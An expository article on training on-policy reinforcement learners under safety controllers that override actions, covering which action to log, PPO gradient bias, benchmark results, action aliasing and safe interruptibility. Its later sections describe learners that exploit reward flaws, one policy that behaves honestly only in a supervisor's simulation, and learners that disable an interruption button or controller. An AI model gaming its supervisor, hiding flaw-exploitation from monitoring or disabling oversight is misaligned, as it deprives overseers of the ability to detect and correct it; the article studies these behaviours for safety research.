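# On-Policy Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Controller That Takes Over

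## The learner, the safety controller and the hidden constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the learner, by trial and error. The learner acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase those rewards. In traffic or on a physical robot, some errors do too much harm, so engineers add a safety controller, a separate system that checks the learner's actions and replaces the ones it judges unsafe. The controller may be software, known as a safety filter or shield, or a person who can take over the controls. It prevents accidents during training, but it also changes the data from which the learner improves. This is a problem for on-policy algorithms, a large family that learns only from what the current policy has just done.

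### The learning rule

A time step begins in some state $s_t$. The learner picks an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a next state $s_{t+1}$. These four items together make up a transition. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner's aim is a policy with a high return, which the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

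$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting mildly favours reaching it sooner.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when $\pi$ chooses every action. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses every action after that. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average in that state.

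A vehicle at an empty crossing makes one decision, and then the episode (one run from start to end) is over. Going earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0.3. If the policy picks each half the time, the value of the state is 0.65, and the advantage is +0.35 for going and −0.35 for waiting.

Policy gradient methods turn advantages into a change of policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[ A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

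Here $J$ is the expected return and $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $a$ more likely in $s$. The advantage scales this move, and a negative advantage reverses it. At the crossing, suppose the probability of "go" is the logistic function of a single parameter. When "go" and "wait" are equally likely, the factor is 0.5 for "go" and −0.5 for "wait". A sample of "go" contributes 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 and a sample of "wait" contributes −0.35 × −0.5 = 0.175, so both push the policy towards going.

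In practice the true advantage is unknown, so algorithms such as A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimate it using a second network, the critic, which estimates $V$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives the building block of these estimates as the residual $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the state the learner reached, minus the estimated value of the state it was in before. The usual estimator adds up these residuals over the following steps, giving later ones less weight. So if a safety controller takes over five steps after an action that the learner chose freely, the controller's actions affect the advantage estimate for the learner's action.

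### Why PPO discards data and Q-learning keeps it

The subscript on the expectation means that the average is over the states and actions that $\pi_\theta$ itself produces. Most of the trouble with overrides comes from this requirement. After one update, $\theta$ has changed, so the old samples come from the previous policy.

On-policy algorithms deal with this by collecting fresh data each time. Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) describe PPO's cycle in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*. The current policy runs for a set number of steps, then the algorithm shuffles the resulting transitions into small batches, makes a few passes over them, and discards them. During those passes the policy drifts from the one that collected the data. PPO therefore multiplies each advantage by the probability ratio $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, and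 it clips the ratio to a band around 1 so that a sample stops influencing the update once the policy has moved far enough. (A2C usually takes one gradient step per batch, so there is hardly any drift to correct.) This makes PPO a little off-policy within each cycle, and Montenegro and colleagues describe the distinction between on-policy and off-policy as a spectrum, but PPO is conventionally called on-policy because it carries no data over to the next cycle.

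Q-learning works from a different equation. It learns a table or network $Q(s,a)$ for the best possible policy and moves each entry towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This requires only a record of what happened after action $a$ in state $s$. It doesn't matter who chose $a$, so the transition can come from last week's policy, a human demonstrator or a safety controller. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) apply the same idea to continuous actions such as steering angles. They store past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them many times, so they learn more from each interaction. Montenegro and colleagues note that these methods also require heavier computation and a good deal of tuning.

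Importance weighting offers a middle ground by correcting old samples with the same kind of probability ratio. Montenegro and colleagues use it to let PPO reuse data from a window of recent iterations. The weights become erratic when the policy that collected the data is very different from the one being trained. They recommend, based on their theory, keeping the policies in the window close together. Data from a safety controller is very far from meeting that condition, because the controller acts only where it disagrees with the learner.

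### What happens at an override

At each step, the policy draws a proposed action, and the safety controller checks it against the current state. The action that then reaches the motors is the executed action, and the environment responds to it with a reward and a next state. The training program logs the transition. If the controller has overridden the learner, the proposed and executed actions differ, and the program has to log one or both. Q-learning naturally uses the executed action. A policy gradient requires the probability of an action under the learner's policy, but that policy didn't draw the executed action.

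*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical safety filter into three parts. A monitor computes a safety margin for the state and perhaps the proposed action, a fallback policy supplies safe actions, and an intervention rule decides when the fallback applies. The rule is usually binary. It passes the proposed action through unchanged when the margin is above a minimum, and otherwise the fallback acts.

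An intervention can last one step or many. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulate a drone whose policy proposes a turn rate at every step. During a takeover, the drone follows a supervisor's turn rate for a bounded interval, while the policy keeps proposing turn rates that the drone does not execute. When the takeover ends, the policy resumes control from wherever the supervisor has flown the drone.

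Controllers differ in what they do when the learner proposes an unsafe action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods with hard guarantees into replacement, projection and masking. A controller can also end the episode.

Replacement discards the learner's proposed action and substitutes a backup. The backup may be drawn at random from the actions that the controller has verified as safe, or it may come from a dedicated failsafe controller. Krasowski and colleagues note that the failsafe controller is the only workable choice when computing the whole safe set takes too long. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a recovery controller for simulated legged robots. Whenever the robot leaves a safe region specified by the designer, this controller steers it back towards upright standing, over as many steps as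 that takes. *RECREG* (2026) trains its backup policy too, separately from the task policy. People can also serve as backups. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), an installer can take control of the robot at any step of a control loop that runs ten times per second, with no blending of the two commands.

With projection, the controller solves a small optimization problem at every step to find the safe action closest to the one the learner proposed. If the learner proposes a steering angle of 20 degrees and anything beyond 12 is unsafe, the vehicle steers at 12 degrees. This requires a sensible measure of distance between actions, which a list of discrete choices often lacks. Projection also maps proposals of 15, 20 and 30 degrees to the same 12 degrees, an effect known as action aliasing.

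In masking, the controller removes the unsafe actions before the policy draws an action and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, so the learner never proposes an unsafe action and there is nothing to override. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every state-action pair in a small grid world with lava, and gives the learner a yes-or-no mask at every training step. Masking takes little computation with a handful of discrete actions but is harder with continuous ones. The continuous version that Krasowski and colleagues propose only works when the full action set and the safe set are boxes with a common centre.

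Some systems stop the run. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) filters actions while the state lies in a certified region, and outside that region the program terminates or resets the episode. This gives the learner a strong signal, but its direction depends on the rewards. The return after an episode ends is zero by convention, so ending early lowers the total return when rewards are positive and raises it when every step has a negative reward.

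Any of these controllers can misjudge danger. A provably safe controller may reject a safe action, but it never allows an unsafe one, provided its model of the system holds. A controller that learns its risk estimates can make either mistake. Some overrides in a training log are therefore false alarms, and the learner cannot identify them from the reward alone.

### The filtered environment

To the learner, controller and environment form a single box: a proposal goes in, and a reward and a next state come out. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define this box by two substitutions. Let $P$ be the original transition probabilities, $r$ the original reward, and $f$ the controller's map from a state and a proposed action to the executed action. The filtered environment then has

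$$P_f(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, f(s,a)), \qquad r_f(s,a) = r(s, f(s,a)).$$

The learner's menu stays the same. An unsafe action remains on it and simply has the consequences of some other action.

If $f$ is a fixed function of the state and the proposal, the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Standard algorithms such as PPO then apply unmodified, as long as the log pairs each reward with the proposed action. Oh and colleagues prove that under an ideal filter, the best policy in this environment, when run with the filter on, is also the best safe policy in the original one. Markgraf and colleagues call this treatment safeguarding the environment, and contrast it with building the safeguard into the policy.

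A lot depends on the condition on $f$, and common designs break it. Daneshmand and colleagues widen the safe region over the course of training, so the controller overrides a proposal early on that it would allow in the same state later. In the drone simulation, the supervisor keeps control for a set interval, so the executed action depends on how long the takeover has lasted. Adding the timer to the state would fix this. $f$ may also depend on something that the controller measures and the learner does not.

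*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) uses a more general model, in which the environment includes a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. This is the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$, given the learner's whole policy $\pi$. A fixed map $f$ is the special case in which $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is the total probability that $\pi$ gives to the proposals $f$ maps to $a$.

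Now put a pedestrian at the crossing. If one is present, the controller turns "go" into "wait", and waiting earns what it always earns.

| | Learner proposes "go" | Learner proposes "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian | vehicle goes, reward 1 | vehicle waits, reward 0.3 |
| Pedestrian present | vehicle waits, reward 0.3 | vehicle waits, reward 0.3 |

The table has no entry for a collision. The original environment would presumably give a collision a very low reward, but no sequence of proposals leads to one in the filtered environment, so collisions never appear in the data. With only two actions, replacement and projection are equivalent here. Masking would remove "go" from the available actions, leaving "wait" with probability one.

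### What the learner may not observe

A safety controller may have better sensors than the learner, although it is convenient to assume that the learner knows the full state. A hidden constraint is a safety constraint that depends on something the learner does not always observe. A learner can be missing any of three things, and it can lack one while having the others, though researchers tend to speak of hidden information as a single thing.

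One is the hazard. At the crossing, a parked van may block the vehicle's camera while the controller has a roadside sensor. Conrad and colleagues describe an aviation version, in which an onboard collision-avoidance system can detect traffic that is missing from the networked data a ground-based policy relies on. In their simulation, the policy's data on nearby aircraft updates only at intervals, includes an indicator of its age, and is sometimes missing. The policy can therefore observe the hazard at some moments but not others, which is why the definition says "not always".

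The learner may also not know the rule $f$. A camera with a clear view of the pedestrian does not show whether the controller steps in at ten metres or at two. In Oh and colleagues' set-up, the learner knows nothing about the filter and can learn about the rule only from rewards and transitions. It can do this when its input contains the relevant facts, because the same state and proposal then consistently lead to the same result.

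The filtered environment, as defined, also gives the learner no signal that its action was swapped. A training program can easily add a flag, and the construction robot's software timestamps every takeover, though it does so to measure how much supervision the robot needs. Sometimes other signals reveal the override. In the crossing example, an unimpeded "go" always earns 1, so a reward of 0.3 after proposing "go" must mean that the controller stepped in. The drone's observations include its recent turn rates as flown, so a policy with a record of its own proposals could spot a mismatch. But these clues, like a flag, arrive after the learner has chosen its action, so they can help only with later choices, and only if the hazard persists into the next step and the policy has a memory.

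A mask differs in this respect because it applies before the learner chooses an action. If the mask removes "go" from the available actions, the learner has in effect learned that someone is behind the van. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) counts this kind of effect as a benefit. Its shield gives the learner extra information about the environment during training, which helps most when rewards are rare.

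Researchers disagree about whether a safety controller that overrides the learner during training helps or hinders learning. Cao and colleagues argue that once the controller takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the learner gets little indication of how to avoid the next intervention. Oh and colleagues report a widespread belief that hard safety constraints hold learning back, but they also cite experiments in which learners trained with a safety controller converged faster because they spent less of their training on failures. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure performance. Daneshmand and colleagues distinguish the return of the learner and recovery controller acting together from the return of the learner alone, and they assume that the controller stays on after training. At the crossing, a policy that always proposes "go" is flawless by the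 joint measure, because it collects 1 whenever the road is clear and the controller stops it whenever it is not. Without the controller, the same policy would drive into the first pedestrian.

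## Which action an overridden step is credited to

When the safety controller at the crossing changes the learner's "go" to "wait", the training program has one reward and two actions it could credit. It can store the reward with the action the learner proposed, the action the vehicle executed, or each in turn. Off-policy algorithms work fairly well with any of these choices, but with PPO the wrong one can produce a policy that the controller still has to override at most steps.

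### What the training program can store

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of training record. In all four, the next state is the one that followed the executed action.

| Their name | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | reward received |
| Adaption penalty | proposed | reward received, less a takeover penalty |
| Safe action | executed | reward received |
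| Both | one record for each action | with the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

There is a reasonable case for the executed action. The record is then a true statement about the original environment: the vehicle waited, and waiting earned 0.3. Storing "go" with a reward of 0.3 looks like an error, since going never earns 0.3. Most designers store the proposed action all the same. Krasowski and colleagues' survey covers 17 general-purpose methods that use replacement or projection. Eleven of them store the proposed action, with or without a penalty, and two store only the executed one. (The other four have special algorithms, do not train with the controller, or do not state a choice.)

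With a mask over discrete actions, the proposed and executed actions are always the same, so the question does not arise. Sometimes the executed action is not available to the policy. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, the failsafe controller could choose any continuous action, while some of the learners had only a short list of discrete ones. Such a policy has no probability for an action off its list, so the experiments left that combination out.

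### Why the proposed action gives the right gradient

Take a single decision in state $s$. The learner draws a proposed action $a$, the controller maps it to $f(s,a)$, and the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s, f(s,a)).$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in $\pi_\theta$. A fixed controller has none of them in its map $f$, so differentiation acts on the probabilities and leaves the rewards alone. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$,

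$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s, f(s,a))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The policy gradient is an average over the learner's own proposals, so combining the reward of each executed action with the log-probability of the proposed one gives an unbiased estimate. Individual samples are noisy, but their errors cancel on average. The estimate is unbiased for the filtered environment, which is where the learner is being trained. The same holds for longer episodes, because the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the proposals.

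The alternative is harder to write down when actions are continuous. If the controller turns every steering angle above 12 degrees into exactly 12, a large share of the probability can fall on that single point. The executed action then has no ordinary probability density there, and so no log-density to differentiate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) avoids this problem by replacing the hard projection with a slightly smoothed one, which sends different proposals to different executed actions. The density of an executed action is then the density of its proposal, multiplied by a factor for how much the smoothed map stretches or squeezes the space at that point. This factor does not depend on $\theta$, so it vanishes from the gradient of the logarithm, leaving the gradient at the proposal. As the smoothing shrinks to zero, the result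 carries over to the hard projection, so the advantage is evaluated at the executed action and the log-probability at the proposed one.

The proof requires that the controller's map not depend on $\theta$. Gros and colleagues note that the simple formula fails if the controller plans ahead using a cost that contains the learner's policy. Their simulation of a two-dimensional linear system that has to stay inside a circle illustrates the method but does not compare it with storing the executed action.

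A2C's advantage estimates use only rewards and state values, so the stored action enters the policy update only through the log-probability. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for algorithms of this type, treating the controller as part of the environment and treating it as part of the policy produce identical updates at every iteration when the log-probability uses the proposed action.

### The crossing with a pedestrian always present

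Suppose there is a pedestrian at every visit, and the learner proposes "wait" with probability 0.1. A single parameter, the logit of "wait", sets this probability through the logistic function. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is then 0.9 for "wait" and −0.1 for "go". The vehicle waits every time and earns 0.3.

If the program credits the proposed action and subtracts no baseline, the expected update to the logit is

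$$0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 \;-\; 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.$$

Zero is correct. The vehicle earns 0.3 whatever the learner proposes, so no change in the policy can raise the return.

If the program credits the executed action, every record contains "wait", and the expected update is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27.$$

This update pushes the learner towards the safe action, but its direction depends on the reward and the baseline, not on safety. In practice, the program subtracts a baseline, usually the critic's estimate of the state's value. The true value here is 0.3, but a critic that is still learning, or that doesn't distinguish this crossing from clear ones, might give 0.5. The update then becomes $(0.3 - 0.5) \times 0.9 = -0.18$, which pushes the learner away from the safe action. This push strengthens as "wait" becomes rarer, because the factor 0.9 rises towards 1. Subtracting a constant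 from all rewards can also make the update negative. If waiting earns −0.7 and there is no baseline, the update is −0.63. If the proposed action is credited instead, the update is zero in all these cases.

An exact baseline does not fix the method either, once the learner has a real choice. Suppose the controller allows a third action, creeping forward, which earns 0.4. The learner proposes "go" with probability 0.8 and each of the other two actions with probability 0.1, so the average reward, which is the exact baseline, is 0.31. Each action now has its own logit.

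| | "go" | "wait" | "creep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of proposal | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward received | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected update, proposed action credited | −0.008 | −0.001 | +0.009 |
| Expected update, executed action credited | 0 | −0.009 | +0.009 |

Both methods favour creeping, but they differ in which actions they make less likely. When the program credits the proposed action, most of the reduction falls on "go", which is responsible for most of the poor outcomes. When it credits the executed action, the logit of "go" does not move and the whole reduction falls on "wait", so the safe action is penalised for the learner's unsafe proposals.

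### What happens to PPO's probability ratio

PPO adds another problem, because its probability ratio corrects for changes in the policy only if the old policy sampled the stored action. Suppose the probability of "wait" rises from 0.1 to 0.2 during the passes over a batch. Over actions sampled from the old policy, the ratio averages $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (0.8/0.9) = 1$, as it should, because reweighting should not change the total weight of the data. But if the log stores only executed actions and the controller always substitutes "wait", the ratio averages 2.

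The right ratio for the executed action would compare how likely the *vehicle* was to wait under the new and old policies. With the controller on, that probability is 1 under both, so the ratio is 1 and its gradient is zero, which matches the calculation for the proposed action. PPO has no access to this probability, so its ratio uses how likely the *learner* was to propose "wait", which had no influence on what happened.

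The numbers are more extreme with continuous actions. Suppose the policy draws steering angles from a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the controller steers at 12 degrees. The policy would almost never draw that angle, which is four standard deviations from the mean. The gradient of its log-density with respect to the mean is four times as large as for a typical proposal of 18 degrees. If the mean moves a tenth of a degree towards 12, the ratio for the executed action rises to 1.22, outside a clipping band of 0.2, while the ratio for the 18-degree proposal rises to 1.05. Clipping limits how far such records can move the policy in each cycle, but it does not change the direction in which they move it.

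### What the benchmark measured

Krasowski and colleagues tested the logging choice on two simulated stabilization tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a two-dimensional quadrotor in place. They trained TD3, SAC, DQN (Q-learning with a deep neural network), and continuous and discrete versions of PPO. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. For the logging comparison, the controller either replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one or projected it onto the safe set.

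The next table gives their results for the trained PPO policies on the quadrotor, over 30 episodes with the controller still on. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| PPO version and controller | Reward, proposed action stored | Reward, executed action stored | Steps overridden, proposed stored | Steps overridden, executed stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, replacement | −0.39 | −0.43 | 23% | 86% |
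| Discrete, replacement | −0.13 | −0.42 | 2% | 82% |
| Continuous, projection | −0.31 | −0.44 | 47% | 68% |
| Discrete, projection | −0.34 | −0.44 | 46% | 74% |

Storing the executed action was worse in every row. The gap in reward is small for continuous PPO with replacement, but the override rates are clearer evidence, since a policy trained on executed actions still proposed unsafe actions at 68 to 86 percent of steps. PPO made 30 passes over each batch of 512 steps, which gave the drift correction many chances to do harm. The choice of action had little effect on the off-policy algorithms. With replacement, switching from proposed to executed actions changed TD3's reward from −0.19 to −0.18 and DQN's from −0.05 to −0.07, and left SAC's at −0.15.

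The pendulum results are less uniform. Continuous PPO with projection fell from −0.06 to −1.14 when the program stored the executed action. Discrete PPO with replacement scored −0.09 either way, and its trained policies needed no overrides.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that storing the executed action does more harm under replacement than under projection because replacement moves the action further from anything the policy would have chosen. Averaged over all five set-ups, their training curves show that storing the executed action helped under projection and hurt under replacement. Within that average, however, PPO did worse with executed actions even under projection. Their practical advice to store executed actions only with off-policy methods fits the PPO results better than the distinction between projection and replacement does.

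Later work does more to support the reasoning than to test the measured effect. Markgraf and colleagues, the closest follow-up, build on the formula from Gros and colleagues and use the proposed action in the log-probability throughout their analysis of stochastic policies. They leave PPO out of their theory because its ratio and clipping would need separate derivations. The direct evidence on PPO therefore comes mainly from one benchmark with two low-dimensional tasks. The effect is in the direction the mathematics predicts, but its size on larger problems is uncertain.

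### Q-learning and the actions it never sees

Q-learning can store the executed action without any of these difficulties in its update, but a problem arises later, when the learner picks the action with the highest estimated value. Under a strict controller, every executed action is safe, so the learner has no data on unsafe actions and may greatly overestimate their values. Gros and colleagues point out that projecting the chosen action onto the safe set does not solve this, because the nearest safe action is not necessarily the best safe action.

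Suppose an obstacle lies ahead, steering 20 degrees right has the highest estimated value, and the safe limit on that side is 12 degrees. Projection reduces the angle to 12 degrees, which might only bring the vehicle to a halt beside the obstacle, while steering 10 degrees left would have taken it past. Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the best action within the safe set instead. The maximum in the learning target must also be taken over safe actions only, or the target will include the value of a next action that the controller would never allow.

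If the program stores the proposed action, Q-learning instead estimates the value of *proposing* 20 degrees, including the effect of the controller's response. The program doesn't need to restrict the maximum, but the estimates are the same for all proposals that lead to the same executed action.

### What the learner ends up optimizing

The choice of which action to log therefore affects which problem the learner solves, as well as the quality of the gradient. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* analyzes this in a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an ordinary decision process with an added function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The learner's policy $\pi$ is called the virtual policy, and the behaviour after overrides is called the empirical policy. The learner sees only executed actions.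 Maximizing total reward and solving the equations behind Q-learning lead to the same policy in an ordinary decision process, but they can lead to different policies when actions are overridden.

The comparison includes Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Where Q-learning's target contains the value of the best next action, Sarsa's contains the value of the next action $a'$ that the policy takes:

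$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a').$$

Overrides make the next action $a'$ in Sarsa's update ambiguous. Langlois and Everitt define Virtual Sarsa, which draws a new $a'$ from the learner's own policy, and Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed action.

A small extension of the crossing example shows how they differ. A vehicle can take a road that leads to the crossing, or a detour worth 0.6. At the crossing, "go" earns 1 and "wait" earns 0.3, but a supervisor changes "go" to "wait" nine times out of ten. The example ignores discounting and assumes the learner has come to prefer "go" at the crossing.

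Q-learning values the road at 1, the value of the best action at the end of it. Virtual Sarsa also values it at 1, because it draws "go" from the learner's policy. Neither accounts for the supervisor, so both take the road. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, which is "wait" nine times out of ten, so it values the road at $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.37$ and takes the detour. At the crossing, however, it still proposes "go", because it compares the values of executed actions there and going is worth more than waiting. It accounts for overrides at later steps, but not for the chance that the action it is proposing will be overridden.

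Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for the environment without overrides if every action is executed in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and they give a small example in which no solution exists. Methods that use only a policy's total reward search for the best policy with overrides included. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep what scores well, are one example.

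Their main experiment has a supervisor who checks the learner in simulation. The learner chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In simulation, completing the task as intended earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In the real task, the same behaviors earn 2 and 3. When the learner enters the real task, the supervisor runs the learner's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives a reward of −3. One time in ten, the environment sends the learner to the task it did not choose.

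In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor vetoed the attempt. Calculated from the stated rewards, this policy earns an average of −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, earning an average of 0.6. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves honestly in simulation, exploits the flaw in the real task and earns 2.7. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring learners arguably preferable because their attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

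Ignoring overrides is not always desirable, though. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced two small tasks that call for opposite treatment of overrides. In one, a robot crosses a warehouse through a cell where an interruption stops it half the time, unless it first takes a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption. In the other, the learner can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Langlois and Everitt ran simplified versions of both. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not press the button, as the designers wanted, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but pressed the button.

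Leike and colleagues explained such differences by whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The differences depend instead on how the learning target treats the override, which the designer can influence by choosing which action to log. If the program stores the proposed action, the random actions after drinking whisky become part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This works when the only part of the policy that affects the override is what it does in the current state, so it cannot work for the supervisor in the simulation experiment, whose decision depends on what the policy would do in a different state.

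PPO with proposed actions follows the gradient of the return with the controller on, so it belongs with the reward-maximizing methods. It can therefore learn to propose actions that the controller will accept, to avoid situations where the controller intervenes, or to disable the controller if the environment allows it.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) how to prevent that last outcome. They wanted a learner that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presented this as a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building systems that do not resist correction.

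El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restate the formal definition. An interruption scheme has three components: a signal $I$ that is 1 when someone has pressed the stop button and 0 otherwise, a probability $\theta_t$ that the interruption takes effect at step $t$, and an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ that then chooses the action. (This $\theta_t$ is unrelated to the policy parameters $\theta$.) The learner's behaviour becomes

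$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{INT}} & \text{with probability } I \cdot \theta_t \\ \pi & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A learner is safely interruptible if, with unlimited training, its own policy converges to one that would collect the most reward possible if it were never interrupted again. The probability $\theta_t$ that the interruption button works starts below 1 so that the learner can still explore, and rises towards 1 so that the button eventually works every time.

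Q-learning meets the definition if it explores enough. Its target uses the best next action regardless of who chose the actions in the data, so interruptions change how often each estimate is updated but not the value it converges to. Standard Sarsa fails to meet the definition because its next action $a'$ comes from the interrupted behaviour. On the road to the crossing, this lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.37 and sends the vehicle on the detour. Virtual Sarsa fixes this by drawing $a'$ from the uninterrupted policy.

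Policy gradients fail too, and Leike and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the data the learner would have seen without interruptions and the data it did see. If the program credits the proposed action, the returns still include the supervisor's interventions, and the detour scores higher, 0.6 to at most 0.37. Crediting the executed action brings back the bias from the earlier calculation. Importance weighting could in principle recover the uninterrupted return, but it would rely on rare records with large weights. If the learner proposes "go" with probability 0.9 and the supervisor blocks nine in ten of those proposals, the vehicle goes in only 9 percent of visits, and each of those records needs a weight of 10.

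The guarantee for Q-learning holds only in the limit, and the schedules that secure it can be extremely slow. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it is enough for the probability of a random exploratory action at step $t$ to be $c/\log t$ and the probability that an interruption fails to take effect to be $c'/\log t$. If both constants equal 1 and an operator tries to interrupt at every step, then after a million steps about one step in 190 is both exploratory and uninterrupted. After a billion, it is about one in 430. They note that they designed these rates for this worst case and that faster schedules may work in practice.

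They also show that the single-learner definition fails when several learners share an environment. In their example, a passenger named Adam often brakes his self-driving car, which also slows the car behind it. Adam does not brake when the second car is very close because he fears a collision, so the second car learns to tailgate even though nobody interrupts it. If the learners can detect interruptions, removing the affected records from the training data restores the guarantee.

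A strict safety controller fails the exploration condition. With a pedestrian always present, the vehicle never executes "go", so Q-learning never updates its estimate for that action. If the table starts at 0, the learner settles on "wait", which earns 0.3, but if it starts at 1, the learner proposes "go" forever. Waiting would be the best policy without interruptions, but collisions never appear in the learner's data, so it settles on waiting only if the starting value happens to favor it.

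## Why overridden steps carry little information

Logging the proposed action gives PPO an unbiased gradient for the filtered environment, but that gradient can be very small. At the crossing with a pedestrian always present, it was zero because the vehicle waited whatever the learner proposed. A controller that lets some proposals through leaves a gradient to follow, but the learner has to estimate it from data that includes many steps where the proposal made no difference. Overrides also do a different kind of harm by changing which states appear in the data.

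### Many proposals, one outcome

Suppose the safety controller limits steering to 12 degrees in some state. The learner proposes 15 degrees, the controller projects this to 12, and the environment returns a reward and a next state. If the learner later proposes 30 degrees in the same state, the controller again steers at 12, so the reward and next state come from the same distribution as before. Any difference between the two rewards is due to chance and averages out over more visits. However long training lasts, these records provide no evidence about whether 15 or 30 degrees was the better proposal, or which was closer to being safe.

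Markgraf and colleagues, who named this effect action aliasing, worked out which proposals a projection maps to the same safe action. Their lemma assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that every action on the straight line between any two safe actions is also safe. At each point on the edge of this set, the normal cone is the collection of directions that point straight out of the set. Every unsafe proposal that lies in one of these directions from an edge point projects back to that point.

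With steering alone, the cone at the 12-degree limit contains every proposal above 12 degrees. Suppose acceleration is a second action, with a limit of 2 m/s². A proposal of 20 degrees and 1 m/s² becomes 12 degrees and 1 m/s². The acceleration is unchanged, so the data can still show whether accelerating harder would have increased the reward. A proposal of 20 degrees and 3 m/s² breaks both limits and becomes the corner action, 12 degrees and 2 m/s², as does a proposal of 30 degrees and 5 m/s². The cone at this corner is a wedge containing every proposal above both limits, so the corner action shows only that the proposal broke both.

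Replacement maps more proposals to the same action than projection does. A failsafe controller that always brakes turns every unsafe proposal in a state into the same action. Cao and colleagues have this kind of controller in mind when they argue that an intervention cuts the link between policy and executed action. Projection cuts that link only in the directions of the normal cone. If the controller draws its backup at random from the safe actions, the unsafe proposals still have the same expected outcome, but individual outcomes vary. The log can then show a proposal of 15 degrees followed by a good result and one of 30 degrees followed by a bad result, for reasons unrelated to either proposal.

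### The flat critic

In a second lemma, Markgraf and colleagues show that aliased proposals have equal action values and equal advantages. A proposal's action value is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and aliased proposals share both. The action value may vary with the proposed steering angle up to 12 degrees, but it is constant beyond that.

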